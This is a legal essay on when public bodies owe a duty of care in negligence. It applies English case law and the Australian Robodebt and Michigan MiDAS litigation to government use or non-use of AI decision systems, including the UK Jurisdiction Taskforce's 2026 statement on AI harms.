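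Another claim in *X v Bedfordshire* came from Newham. A girl interviewed by a social worker and a psychiatrist gave the first name of the man who had abused her. They assumed she meant her mother's partner, but she meant another man of the same name who had once lived at the address. She spent almost a year in foster care. The House of Lords rejected her claim partly because the two professionals had not assumed any responsibility towards her. Reed held that this reasoning was mistaken. On her account, they had harmed her themselves by having her taken from her home, so she did not need an exception, unlike the Bedfordshire children, whose council had left them where they were.

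### Assumed responsibility

A public body assumes responsibility for someone when it undertakes, by words or conduct, to take care to protect her. Judges can infer this undertaking, usually because the body could foresee that she would rely on it to take care. Hospitals give such an undertaking to their patients, schools to their pupils, and councils to children they take into care.

*Kent v Griffiths* shows how little a public body may have to say before it must protect someone. In February 1991 a woman had an asthma attack, and at 4.25 in the afternoon her doctor asked the London Ambulance Service to send an ambulance immediately. The control room replied "okay doctor". At 4.38 the service told the patient's husband that the ambulance was seven or eight minutes away, and at 4.54 it told the doctor that it would be a couple more minutes. The ambulance arrived at 5.05, having taken 34 minutes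 to travel six and a half miles. The patient suffered a respiratory arrest and brain damage. The trial judge found that the ambulance should have come at least 14 minutes sooner and that this would very probably have prevented the arrest. The doctor said that if she had known how long it would take, she would probably have asked the husband to drive his wife to hospital.

The ambulance service argued that, like a fire brigade, it had no duty to answer the call, and that the law should treat it as a volunteer. Woolf thought it "wholly inappropriate" to call people volunteers when the public paid them to provide a health service. The service owed a duty because it had accepted a call for one named patient. Woolf added that the answer might differ if no ambulance had been free, or if the complaint had been about how many ambulances the service ran.

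Part of his reasoning, that refusing the call would have been irrational, has not lasted. Four years later, in *Gorringe*, Lord Hoffmann all but abandoned the idea that irrationality could help to create a duty. The result still stands, but later judges have put more weight on the assurances. In *Michael*, by contrast, the call handler promised only to pass the call to the South Wales Police and did not say how quickly they would respond, so the police had not assumed responsibility. The claim depends on this difference between the two kinds of reply, which a frightened caller may not notice.

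The promise can be made to someone other than the person in danger. Mr Justice King's judgment in *Sherratt v Chief Constable of Greater Manchester Police* (2018) describes how a mother rang 999 one Sunday evening in January 2012 because she was gravely worried about her adult daughter. The call handler assured her that officers would go to the house as a priority and arrange transport to hospital if necessary. Officers went there three and a half hours later, got no answer and did not get in. The next morning officers found the daughter dead, and the parties accepted that she had taken her own life. The trial judge found that without the assurance the mother would have called an ambulance, asked others for help or gone to the house herself. In this she differed from Ms Woodcock's neighbour, who had received a similar assurance.

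King held that the police owed the daughter a duty of care, particularly because the call handler had told the mother "that she need do no more". Deka Chambers' *Assumption of responsibility* (2019), a barrister's commentary, found this unpersuasive and questioned the comparison with *Kent*. The police had argued that a duty to prevent self-harm normally requires control over the person, such as a prison has over a prisoner. The court did not decide whether the police had been careless or whether a faster response would have saved the daughter.

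Claims against social services have mostly failed, because a council that investigates a danger is not promising to remove it. According to the claim in *Poole*, the council housed a mother and her two sons, aged nine and seven, next to a family it knew was persistently antisocial. The neighbours abused and attacked them for years. The elder boy was severely disabled, and the younger one ran away at ten, leaving a suicide note. Social workers assessed the boys repeatedly, and the council twice admitted assessing the younger one badly. The boys' lawyers argued that by investigating and monitoring the danger, the council had accepted responsibility for dealing with it.

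The Supreme Court refused to let the claim go to trial. Reed said the council had not been providing a service on which the family could be expected to rely. The mother was anxious for the council to act, "but anxiety does not amount to reliance". A council official had written to her about "our duty of care towards you and your family", but Reed said nobody can create a duty of care simply by stating that it exists. He accepted that a council's behaviour towards a particular family might show that it had taken responsibility for protecting them, but the boys' lawyers had not described any such behaviour.

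The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of HXA v Surrey County Council* (2023) covers two further claims. One came from a woman whose mother's partner had repeatedly raped her when she was a child. The council had decided to do "keeping safe" work with her but never did. The court held that neither the decision nor the failure to carry it out amounted to an assumption of responsibility. The other came from a disabled boy whom his council placed in foster care for about one night a fortnight and one weekend every two months. According to the claim, his parents were hitting him and overmedicating him at home. His parents kept parental responsibility and the council had a legal duty to return him to them, so it had not undertaken to protect him at home.

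The court added that a child does not have to prove that she specifically relied on something the council said or did. That seems to conflict with *Poole*, where the lack of any expected reliance was a main reason for rejecting the claim. The two decisions are probably consistent if foreseeable reliance is the usual, but not the only, evidence that a body has taken on someone's protection. Even so, a council that decides to protect a child and then forgets is no more liable than one that never decided to, just as Tower Hamlets was no more liable for having written inspection procedures.

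### Preventing someone else from helping

On 17 May 2010 an attacker hit Michael Darnley, aged 26, on the head, and a friend drove him to a hospital in Croydon. The receptionist told him he would have to wait up to four or five hours. In fact a triage nurse, who decides how urgently patients need a doctor, would have seen him within 30 minutes. He felt too ill to stay and left after 19 minutes without telling the staff. He collapsed at his mother's house and suffered permanent brain damage. The trial judge found that Darnley would have stayed if he had known he would be seen within 30 minutes, and that he would have made a nearly full recovery if he had collapsed in the hospital. But the judge and a majority of the Court of Appeal held that the hospital trust was not liable.

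The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Lord Lloyd-Jones (2018), in *Darnley v Croydon Health Services NHS Trust*, did not need an exception, because Darnley had become a patient when the receptionist booked him in and the trust already had a duty not to injure its patients. That duty included taking care not to give them misleading information that might lead to injury, and it applied even though the receptionist had no medical training. Lloyd-Jones thought the appeal judges had overstated the risk that hospitals would tell receptionists to say nothing, or that the law would expect them to predict waits to the minute. He said the pressure on a busy department is relevant to whether its staff took reasonable care, not to whether the trust owes a duty. The court held that giving Darnley the information was negligent, because it is foreseeable that a person who expects to wait four or five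 hours may leave.

Leggatt and Burrows, drawing on *Kent* and *Darnley*, held that preventing others from helping is a way of making matters worse, and so not really an exception. Everyone has a duty not to create an unreasonable and foreseeable risk of physical injury to others. Removing something that was protecting them can create such a risk, as it did when the Hampshire fire brigade turned off the sprinklers. Leggatt and Burrows saw no material difference between removing a protective object and deterring a person from helping. Tofaris and Steel had themselves written that the police make the situation worse when they get involved in this way.

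The court took its statement of the principle from a textbook by Nicholas McBride and Roderick Bagshaw. In a new edition published after the hearing, they doubted the principle, partly because the Court of Appeal's decision in *Tindall* seemed to contradict it. The Supreme Court held that their earlier statement was correct.

The classification affects what a claimant must prove. The officers on the A413 had no communication with Mr Tindall, so they could not have assumed responsibility for him. A claim that they had deterred a rescuer required no communication with Mr Tindall, but it did require proof that they knew, or ought to have known, that their conduct might have this effect.

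That condition is demanding, because even forcing Mr Kendall into the ambulance would not have created a duty to other drivers if the officers had no reason to think he would warn them. The rest of the test is easier to meet. It did not require the officers to have told him to stop, or to have been careless before he left, because they could be careless later by failing to remove the risk they had created. Mrs Tindall argued in the alternative that the fire crew would have stayed if the police had not come. This failed partly because there was no evidence that the crew would have stayed, or that the police could have foreseen it.

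Mrs Tindall's barristers, in Doughty Street Chambers' *Tindall and another (Appellants) v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police (Respondent)*, called the judgment "a welcome change of direction" after a run of restrictive decisions. They had lost the appeal, so they had an interest in finding something good in the judgment. The police cases the Court of Appeal decided three months later suggest the change was small.

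### Control and status

The leading case on control is *Dorset Yacht* (1970). Prison officers took some young offenders to an island in Poole Harbour for a training exercise. During the night seven of them escaped, boarded a yacht and damaged it. The House of Lords held that the Home Office owed the yacht's owner a duty of care because the boys were under its control. Some lawyers say instead that the duty arose because the Home Office created the danger by bringing the boys there. In an earlier case, a three-year-old ran out of a council's nursery school into the road. A lorry driver died swerving to avoid him, and the driver's widow won damages from the council.

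In both cases the defendant had charge of a person. Mrs Tindall's lawyers argued that control over a thing or a natural hazard should count as well. They relied on a decision that a landowner whose tree was struck by lightning had to take care to stop the resulting fire from spreading to his neighbour's land. Leggatt and Burrows left open whether the principle could extend to a public road, because the police had not taken control of the ice. The police had dealt with Mr Kendall's car, 184 metres from the fatal crash, and had not inspected the ice. Mrs Tindall's complaint that they ignored the danger therefore undermined her argument that they controlled it. Her lawyers also conceded that an unused power to take control is not enough. A body that never takes charge of a danger is therefore safer from this kind of claim than one that takes charge and then leaves.

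Status is the least useful item on the list for someone suing a public body. Tofaris and Steel argued that the police have a special status because they are the main body legally entitled to use force to protect people, and because victims usually cannot protect themselves. On that view, the police would owe a duty to anyone they knew, or should have known, to be at special risk. The argument explains why people expect more of the police, and does so better than the comparison with a bystander. But it contradicts *Michael*, as Tofaris and Steel recognised when they called for the court to overturn that decision. Nobody asked the court in *Tindall* to do so, and Leggatt and Burrows thought such a request would have been unrealistic.

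### What an AI system would have to do

None of these cases involved an AI decision system, but they indicate which facts would matter. An automated message telling a named patient that an ambulance will reach her in eight minutes looks much like the assurances in *Kent*. It should make no difference that no employee wrote the message, because in *Darnley* the duty belonged to the hospital trust, whoever gave the information. A message telling her only that her request has been received and forwarded is closer to *Michael*. If a council's system gives a child a high risk score and schedules a visit that nobody makes, the council has probably assumed no more responsibility than Surrey did when it resolved to do its "keeping safe" work. A hospital that offers its patients a symptom checker differs from the council because it is providing a service on which it can expect them to rely.

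For a claim based on preventing others from helping, someone outside the body must have held back because of the system, and the body must have been able to foresee this. Computer records might make that easier to prove than it was on the A413, for example if they showed that patients often went home after seeing a long waiting time on a screen. (Software that replaces a body's own staff raises a different problem, since they were never an outside source of help.)

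Predicting a danger does not give a public body control over it. If software correctly identified a man who was about to attack his former partner, the police would have no more control over him than before. A prison's duty comes from custody, so the prison would owe it before any software began to schedule checks on prisoners. The status of the police would not create a duty while *Michael* remains good law, because a force does not acquire a general duty to protect potential victims by getting better at identifying them.

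## Can people sue when a government AI system runs and harms them?

A public body that runs an AI decision system has acted, so a person harmed by the system may not need any of the exceptions that allow claims over failures to help. If hospital software misreads a scan and a patient goes untreated, she can rely on the duty that hospitals owe their patients. But the best-known government systems caused a different kind of harm by demanding money that people did not owe. The old rule allows people to sue over careless action, but it helped those people much less than it appears to.

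Negligence law protects people against physical injury and property damage more readily than against financial loss alone. A driver who carelessly breaks someone's leg must pay for the injury and for the wages lost while it heals. But if a person's carelessness causes someone else only financial loss, which lawyers call pure economic loss, he normally owes her no duty of care unless he has assumed responsibility for protecting her from that loss. People also normally can't recover damages in negligence for distress that falls short of a recognised psychiatric illness.

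People who claim benefits face a further difficulty in suing, because the legislation usually gives them a right of appeal instead. In an English case from the late 1980s, an official refused a man unemployment benefit, a tribunal reversed the decision, and he sued the department for negligence. The Court of Appeal struck out his claim, largely because he already had a right of appeal.

It also matters whether the system withholds money or takes it. A department that wrongly refuses a benefit has arguably only failed to help, like the council in Lord Hoffmann's example of the homeless person. A department that wrongly demands money leaves the person worse off than if it had never started checking, so that claim should be easier to win. This was tested on a very large scale in Australia.

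### How Robodebt produced debts

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian national government, known as the Commonwealth, used an automated system nicknamed Robodebt to look for people it had overpaid in social security benefits. The system followed a simple rule rather than learning from data. Justice Murphy described the rule in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021).

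Recipients had to report their income every fortnight, and the size of their benefit depended on that fortnight's income. The tax office held figures for longer periods. Robodebt spread the tax office figure evenly over all the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the person had reported.

Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claims benefit. She reports all of this correctly. The tax office records A$26,000 for the year, which averages to A$1,000 a fortnight. The system therefore assumes she earned A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefit, when she correctly reported no income, and calculates that she was overpaid. Averaging also understates her income in the fortnights when she worked, but this does not reduce the debt because she received no benefit then.

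Averaging is accurate only for people with a steady wage, and many people on benefits have casual or intermittent work. The Commonwealth left it to them to correct the errors. The system sent them letters asking them to confirm or update their income, sometimes for periods several years earlier, and many struggled to find old payslips and bank statements. If they did not send enough evidence by the deadline, the system used the averaged figures and notified them that they owed a debt.

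The Commonwealth unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people in this way. It recovered about A$751 million from some 381,000 of them, partly through private debt collectors.

People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, and some did. By the end of May 2017, the tribunal had rejected debts based on averaging in about 29 decisions. The Commonwealth neither changed the system nor challenged those decisions in court. It did not concede until November 2019, when it agreed in a test case that the debt was invalid. This history weakens the argument that a right of appeal makes damages unnecessary, because each successful appeal dealt with one person's debt while the system went on producing others.

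### The class action

The class action covered about 648,000 people and made two claims. The first was in negligence, for financial loss and for the stress, anxiety and stigma that the demands caused. The second was for unjust enrichment, which requires a defendant to give back money it had no right to receive. A claimant in unjust enrichment does not have to show that the defendant owed a duty of care or was careless.

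The parties settled, and in June 2021 Justice Murphy considered whether the terms were fair. He called Robodebt a "massive failure of public administration" and said that ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw in averaging. But he thought the negligence claims were weak and doubted that the claimants could establish a duty of care.

Murphy was estimating the claim's chances rather than trying it, so his doubt was not a final ruling. The legal scholar Qian (2026) reports in *Challenging a 'Hurt First, Fix Later' Algorithmic System* that Murphy noted the alleged duty fell outside the known categories and was "novel and untested". In such cases, Australian judges weigh a list of "salient features" of the relationship between the parties. The Commonwealth had also relied on earlier decisions about officials who handle social security claims. Murphy reached the same result as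 those decisions, but for different reasons. In reaching this view, he took account of the legislation itself, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*.

Governments sometimes lose negligence claims for financial loss. Mondaq's *Novel duty of care principles and analysis* describes an action against the Australian state of Victoria, in which the plaintiffs claimed that public servants' failure to publish a statutory notice had harmed their harvesting. The judge found for them in February 2026. But the case also involved a representation that an individual official had allegedly made, so it was closer to the English cases on assumed responsibility than to letters that a computer sent to hundreds of thousands of strangers.

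The Robodebt class action settled mainly on the strength of its unjust enrichment claim. That claim had good prospects for people whose money the Commonwealth had taken on the basis of income averaging, and Justice Murphy thought negligence would add little because it mostly concerned the same losses. The Commonwealth had already refunded A$707.9 million and promised the rest, so the remaining dispute was largely about interest. It agreed to pay another A$112 million, including legal costs, without admitting liability. About 394,000 people shared this sum, an average of less than A$300 each. Each person's share depended on how much the Commonwealth had taken from them and how long it had kept the money.

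This remedy was easy to prove, unlike negligence, but it was based on what the government had gained, whereas negligence damages are based on what the victims suffered. The roughly 50,000 people who had received a demand but paid nothing got no money, however frightened they had been. About 202,000 others got nothing because their debts rested on payslips and similar evidence rather than on averaging. Several hundred people filed objections to the settlement, which calculated payments from interest and could not take distress into account. Some wrote of suicidal thoughts, and a mother told the court that her son had killed himself after a demand for money that she said he did not owe.

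### Bad faith

Misfeasance in public office looks better suited to such a case, since only a public officer can commit it and the claimant need not prove a duty of care. The difficulty is that the claimant must prove the officer acted in bad faith. The Australian Government Solicitor's *Misfeasance in public office* (2020) describes two kinds of bad faith that suffice. In the first, called targeted malice, the officer uses a power intending to harm the claimant. In the second, the officer knows that he is exceeding his powers and will probably cause harm, or suspects both and goes ahead without caring.

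The second kind depends on what the official actually thought. An official who sees the risk and deliberately ignores it commits the tort, but one who never notices the problem does not, even if he was grossly negligent and any competent official would have realised the truth.

*Misfeasance in Public Office* (Aronson, 2011) traces this requirement through leading cases in Australia, New Zealand, England and Canada. In the Australian case, stock inspectors who suspected disease told the Mengel family not to take their cattle to market. The inspectors had no power to do so, but both they and the family believed they had, and the family lost the case. The House of Lords took much the same approach to a claim that the Bank of England had been too slow to close a failing bank. Aronson explains that the courts did not want to create a general right to compensation for official incompetence. The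 usual view is that making the state pay for every invalid decision would be ruinously expensive. The House of Lords has also held that a claimant must prove material loss, so outrage at an official's conduct is not enough.

The courts have not relaxed the mental element since. In 2026 the New South Wales Court of Appeal considered a claim by Mr Tsakirios, whom the police had prosecuted for an armed robbery before the case collapsed. The judges held that a claimant need not show that the officer owed him a personal duty, and that an unlawful omission can sometimes count as misfeasance (Gilbert, 2026, *NSW Court of Appeal Clarifies Misfeasance in Public Office*). Mr Tsakirios still lost, because the investigating officer had genuinely believed she was acting properly.

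Large automated programmes make bad faith especially hard to prove. The Australian Government Solicitor points out that officials are unlikely to abuse their powers knowingly, in public and on a large scale. In practice, a claimant may almost have to show that an official received clear legal advice that the programme was unlawful and chose to ignore it. The software itself has no state of mind, and the claimant cannot add together what several officials knew. If one person designs the software, another approves it and a third sends out the letters, there may be no one with the necessary state of mind.

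In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that anyone in charge of Robodebt had known it was unlawful. He wrote that one should usually choose a "stuff-up" over a conspiracy as the explanation. In 2023 a royal commission reported that departmental lawyers had advised before the scheme began that averaging did not fit the legislation. In September 2024 the claimants' lawyers appealed against the first settlement so they could add a claim of misfeasance in public office.

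The Commonwealth settled again in September 2025, for A$548.5 million, and Justice Beach of the Federal Court approved the terms on 23 June 2026 (SBS News, 2026, *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*). About 125,000 registered claimants will share A$475 million, an average of A$3,800 each. The settlement also includes up to A$13.5 million in legal costs. SBS News puts the programme's total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. In August, the company that had funded the class action went to an appeal court over its payout (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). The government also planned a law to exempt the compensation from tax and income tests (AAP News, *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

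No court decided whether the misfeasance claim was valid. The second settlement suggests the Commonwealth took it seriously, but the claim became credible only after a public inquiry with powers that no ordinary claimant has. People harmed by a less notorious system are unlikely to learn what its officials were thinking.

### Michigan's fraud system

In the United States, Michigan's unemployment agency began using a system called MiDAS in 2013 that compared records and automatically accused people of fraud. It falsely accused nearly 40,000 people, according to *Governing with AI* by Régis, Martin-Bariteau and colleagues. The penalty could be several times the alleged overpayment, and the agency collected it by taking people's tax refunds and part of their wages.

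An ordinary negligence claim was unlikely to succeed, because a Michigan statute protects state agencies from most tort claims over their governmental functions. The victims relied instead on the state constitution, which forbids the state to take property without due process, meaning fair notice and a fair chance to respond. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held by four votes to three that they could seek damages directly under that guarantee. The majority said that such damages are available unless the constitution leaves enforcement to the legislature or the legislature has already provided an adequate remedy, and found that neither exception applied. The state later agreed to pay US$20 million.

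The Michigan majority therefore asked whether the remedy that the legislature had provided was good enough, whereas the English judges in the unemployment benefit case counted the existence of an appeal heavily against a claim for damages.

### A duty of care for welfare algorithms

Qian argues that negligence should cover these cases. She writes mainly about Britain, where the Department for Work and Pensions uses algorithms to look for benefit fraud. The department has wrongly flagged more than 200,000 people for possible fraud or error. However, the Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, found no evidence that the department's algorithms had caused undue harm or financial loss. Qian thinks government agencies should owe a duty of care to the people their systems assess, in both designing and operating those systems.

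For harm caused by operating a government AI system, Qian relies on *Dorset Yacht*, the case about the escaped young offenders. The House of Lords accepted that running an open institution was a matter of policy, but the officers who went to bed and left the boys unsupervised were not making policy. Qian applies the same distinction to welfare. The government may decide whether to use algorithms, but processing a person's data and deciding their case are operations, which officials must carry out carefully.

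For design, she cites *Dutton v Bognor Regis* (1972), in which a council inspector had carelessly approved a house's foundations. Lord Denning held that the council's control over building work was so extensive that it had a duty to exercise it with reasonable care. Qian says that an agency has even more control over an automated system, while the people it assesses have hardly any. A design fault can also affect millions of people at once, whereas a human caseworker can handle only a limited number of files. She adds that the government built Robodebt in a fixed sequence of stages, with little chance to correct earlier ones.

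Qian acknowledges that she relies on cases that courts have since overruled or sidelined. The House of Lords overruled *Dutton* in 1990 along with *Anns*, and English judges now seldom decide cases by separating policy from operations. She says she uses the older cases for their reasoning, not as binding authority. The judges in those cases worried about unequal power, control, vulnerability and reliance, and she argues that the same concerns arise when software decides who owes the state money. She points out that courts still give weight to these concerns. In a 1999 Australian case, for instance, Chief Justice Gleeson treated knowledge of a vulnerable and reliant group as a significant factor in establishing a duty of care.

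This is a reasonable argument for persuading a court to change the law, but a less convincing guide to what a court would do now. The House of Lords rejected *Dutton* because it allowed damages for pure economic loss, which is the main loss welfare algorithms cause and the one Qian needs the precedent to cover.

She also overstates how much Justice Murphy's judgment supports her argument. He said that the Commonwealth had "completely failed" in an obligation, but he meant its obligation to have a legal basis for a debt before demanding it. He also said that the hardship could have been avoided, but he meant that the Commonwealth could have followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them. Neither remark was about how carefully anyone had designed the software.

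Her proposal may nevertheless be easier to defend under current English law than she suggests. An agency that collects a false debt has made matters worse, so a person who pays can show that it did more than fail to help without relying on the distinction between policy and operations. That person still needs a reason why a careless agency should be liable for financial loss, and vulnerability and control are probably the best reasons available.

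### When the software came from a supplier

The claim is more straightforward when a system causes physical injury, but the public body may then blame the software or the company that supplied it. On 7 July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce published a legal statement that addresses both arguments. The Ministry of Justice supports the Taskforce, and Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs it (Fountain Court Chambers, *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms*, 2026). The statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues), covers only harm that nobody intended. It is not law, but English judges have adopted earlier Taskforce statements on other technologies, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

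Under vicarious liability, an employer is normally liable for a wrong that an employee commits at work, even if the employer was not at fault. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* explains why the Taskforce thinks this rule cannot apply to an AI system. The rule makes one person answer for a wrong for which another person is liable, and an AI system cannot be liable for anything because it is not a person in law. But if a nurse carelessly misuses an AI system, her employer is liable for what she did, as Burges Salmon's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong* points out.

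The argument is sound, but it could leave a gap. When a caseworker or a radiologist makes a careless mistake, the claimant needs to prove only that. When software makes the same mistake, she has to find a careless human being somewhere behind it. The barrister Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, lists what a court might examine, including how the body tested the system, whether it took reasonable steps to choose a suitable model, and whether using AI was reasonable at all. (The Taskforce also thinks that not using AI could sometimes be negligent.)

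It may be hard to prove that such a failing caused the injury if nobody can explain why the software produced a particular output. If the gap in the evidence is the defendant's fault, for example because it did not keep records of the inputs when it should have, judges can read the claimant's evidence generously. Mandagere reports that the Taskforce also raises the bolder possibility that a claimant might have to show only that the defendant's carelessness materially increased the risk of injury. English courts have so far kept that approach largely to diseases caused by asbestos, so a claimant cannot safely rely on it.

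Hospital patients may not have to identify who was careless, because some duties are non-delegable. A body with such a duty can give the work to someone else but remains liable if that person does it carelessly. In the Taskforce's example, an NHS trust, the public body that runs a hospital, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer and uses it on patients. The trust cannot escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in the tool, because diagnosis is an integral part of the care the trust has taken on. According to the law firm Mills & Reeve, the Taskforce added this discussion after consulting on a draft, and a trust held liable can seek a contribution from whoever was at fault. A lawyer writing in Legal Futures' *The NHS, healthtech and legal risk* reports that patients are already bringing claims against trusts over AI failures.

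The example applies only to a trust that treats the patient itself. Deka Chambers' *Outsourcing of NHS services* (2020) describes a patient who suffered severe brain injuries after allegedly negligent care at an out-of-hours clinic. A private company ran the clinic for the local NHS body, and the High Court held that the NHS body did not owe patients a non-delegable duty. If that company had used a faulty diagnostic tool, the patient would presumably have had to sue the company or the developer. Someone like the Robodebt claimants would be in an even weaker position. The Taskforce's examples of non-delegable duties concern patients, employees and people endangered by work on the highway, and extending those duties to someone whose only injury is a debt she did not owe would be a considerable step.

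## Can people sue when a public body never adopted an AI system?

In England, an injured person's right to sue depends on whether the public body already owed her a duty of care. If it did not, her claim fails, because a body that doesn't adopt a useful system has only failed to confer a benefit. But a hospital owes its patients a duty of care from the moment it accepts them. If it treats a patient without a tool that any competent hospital would have used, she can argue that it treated her carelessly.

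### Police, floods and storms

Suppose the police in *Michael* could have bought software that recognises when an emergency caller is about to be attacked, and that it would have marked the victim's first call for an immediate response. Her family would still lose their claim, because her former boyfriend killed her and the lack of software left her no worse off than if the police had done nothing. A flood authority that keeps an old river model when a better one is on sale is in the same position, because the flood would have happened even if the authority had done nothing.

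These claims fail because the police force owed the claimant no duty, so the judge never considers how accurate the software was, what it cost or how many other forces used it. A force has the same defence even if the system it turned down was free and nearly faultless. This follows from Lord Hoffmann's remarks in *Gorringe* on irrational failures to help.

A public body can owe a duty of care to one person and not to another. The ambulance service in *Kent v Griffiths* had accepted a call for a named patient, so it owed her a duty. A patient in her position today might complain that the service sent a crew without route-planning software that every comparable service used, but someone whose call nobody answered could not. Similarly, the police owe a duty of care to a prisoner in their cells, so a prisoner's family could argue that a careful force would have fitted a cheap sensor that detects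 when someone stops breathing.

Even then, Lord Woolf's warning in *Kent* may count against the claimant. He said the answer might differ if the complaint were about how many ambulances the service ran, and a complaint about software the service never bought is also partly about how it spent its money.

### The radiologist without the software

Well before the Taskforce he chairs published its legal statement, Sir Geoffrey Vos told professional negligence lawyers that claims would probably arise as much from not using AI as from using it (*Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos 2024). His main example was a doctor who refuses to use an available tool for diagnosing cancer.

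The July 2026 statement by Lavy and colleagues takes the same view. According to Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*, the test is whether a competent person with similar seniority and expertise ought to have used AI for the task. Judges will look at any guidance from the relevant professional body and at expert evidence about what competent people in the field do. The statement treats AI like any other tool a professional might use.

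Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* describes the statement's three examples. A radiologist does not use an extremely effective system for identifying tumours, although it was available at a reasonable cost. An auditor does not use AI to look for fraud among similar transactions too numerous for a person to review individually. A solicitor does not advise a client to consider an AI-assisted tool to review a very large number of documents. According to the statement, the standard of reasonable care rises as technology improves, so a method that was acceptable a few years ago may now be careless.

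All three examples are hypothetical. Vos wrote in his foreword that few cases about liability for AI had reached the courts, and the commentaries by Browne Jacobson, Clyde & Co (*UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms*, 2026) and Mills & Reeve (*FutureProof*, 2026) cite no claim brought over a failure to use AI. The nearest thing to a decision is a procedural ruling in *Gormsen v Meta* (2025), where the Competition Appeal Tribunal declined to treat AI-assisted document review as necessarily experimental and accepted that better technology can change how much searching is reasonable. The tribunal did not order anyone to use AI, and the case was not a negligence claim.

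The statement may not apply fully to public bodies, since Burges Salmon list "issues arising from the use of AI by public authorities" among the subjects it excludes. The exclusion can't cover everything a public hospital does, because the statement uses an NHS trust as an example of a defendant that cannot blame its software supplier. It presumably covers questions specific to public bodies, such as how closely a court may examine their budgets. That question would probably arise if a patient sued a hospital for never buying an AI tool.

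The problem with her radiologist example is that it combines two decisions, the radiologist's about whether to use the software and the NHS trust's about whether to buy it. If the radiologist had the software on her screen and ignored it, the patient has an ordinary claim for careless treatment, and the trust is vicariously liable. But if the trust never bought the software, the radiologist could not have used it, and individual doctors seldom control what a trust buys. The patient would then have to show that the trust itself was careless in how it equipped its radiology department.

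The trust would reply that it had a fixed budget and spent the money on nurses or a new scanner. After *Darnley*, this reply should not prevent a duty of care, because the Supreme Court treated pressure on a busy department as relevant only to whether the staff had taken reasonable care. The reply could still persuade a judge that the trust had not been careless. The patient's claim would be strongest if the tool was cheap, the evidence for it was good and similar hospitals already used it.

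### A responsible body of opinion

Judges usually defer to responsible medical opinion on whether a doctor should have used a particular technique. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a psychiatric patient had electroconvulsive therapy without a muscle relaxant, and the convulsions broke his hips. Some doctors gave relaxants routinely, while others thought the drugs carried their own risks. The judge told the jury that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, even if other doctors disagree. The jury found for the hospital.

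*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) added the condition that expert opinion must withstand logical analysis. The House of Lords held that a judge may reject a body of expert opinion that does not, but that this will rarely be right. In that case, a doctor did not come when nurses called her to a two-year-old boy who was having trouble breathing. His heart stopped and he suffered brain damage. The hospital admitted that she should have come, but she said that she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had. Expert witnesses disagreed about whether that would have been reasonable, and the boy's family lost.

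Under these tests, a hospital that does not use AI is safe from liability as long as a responsible group of radiologists also does not use it and has a logical reason. Even if a tool outperforms doctors in a trial, radiologists could reasonably doubt that it would do as well on their own scanners and patients, or worry that colleagues would come to rely on it and stop checking scans carefully.

Vandercruyssen and Drawbell, in *The evolving standard*, a commentary on the Taskforce's draft, expect that failing to use AI will rarely be negligent at present. They list confidentiality, data security, regulatory limits, unreliability and cost among the good reasons for declining a tool. But they say professionals should think these reasons through when they decide, not reconstruct them later as a general objection to AI. This suggests a trust that examined a tool and rejected it would be safer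 than one that never considered it. Strictly, though, the *Bolam* test is whether the practice was defensible, so a trust that never considered the tool could still win if other competent hospitals had good reasons for doing without it.

Vandercruyssen and Drawbell also warn that following professional guidance will not defeat every claim, because *Bolitho* requires even a consensus to be logical. Simmons & Simmons' *AI x Dispute Resolution* makes the same point about common market practice. But *Bolitho* would be of little help to an English patient who wanted to show that a whole profession had been too slow, and the patient might turn instead to an American case about tugboats.

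### Radios on the tugs

In March 1928, two tugs, the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper*, were towing coal barges from Virginia up the east coast of the United States. A gale caught them off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. The government had broadcast a storm warning by radio. Four other tugs on the same route received it and took shelter, but the only radios on the *Montrose* and the *T.J. Hooper* were the masters' own sets, which were out of order.

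The tug owners argued that tug companies did not normally supply radios. The trial judge thought radios were used almost universally on the coast, so the owners had fallen below the usual standard. On appeal, in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand found that only one company supplied its tugs with radios, while the others left the matter to their crews. He still held the owners liable, because a whole industry "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". A good receiver cost little and was reliable if maintained, and a tug with a long tow was especially vulnerable to bad weather.

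Hand's reasoning would help a patient whose hospital was no slower than others to adopt a tool. If the tool is cheap, reliable and aimed at a serious danger, a hospital should not be excused for lacking it just because every other hospital lacks it too. Hand's test is also easier to meet than *Bolitho*'s. He decided for himself what care required, whereas an English judge would first have to find that the doctors defending the old practice had no logical basis for their view. American decisions do not bind English courts, so the patient could use the case only as an argument.

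The T.J. Hooper would not help people suing a police force or a flood authority for failing to protect them. The tug owners already had a duty to tow the barges in their charge with proper equipment, and Judge Hand was deciding what that duty required. A closer parallel to the police cases would be a claim that the government should have broadcast weather warnings in the first place.

### Eighty cancers in a hundred

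A patient who proves that her hospital should have used a tool must still prove that the tool would more likely than not have made a difference to her.

Suppose 100 people with cancer have scans. The hospital's radiologists find 80 of the cancers and miss 20. With the software, they would have found the same 80 and 12 more. A patient whose cancer they missed therefore had a 60 per cent chance (12 in 20) that the software would have led to an earlier diagnosis, which is enough. If they would have found only six more with the software, her chance would have been 30 per cent and her claim would fail.

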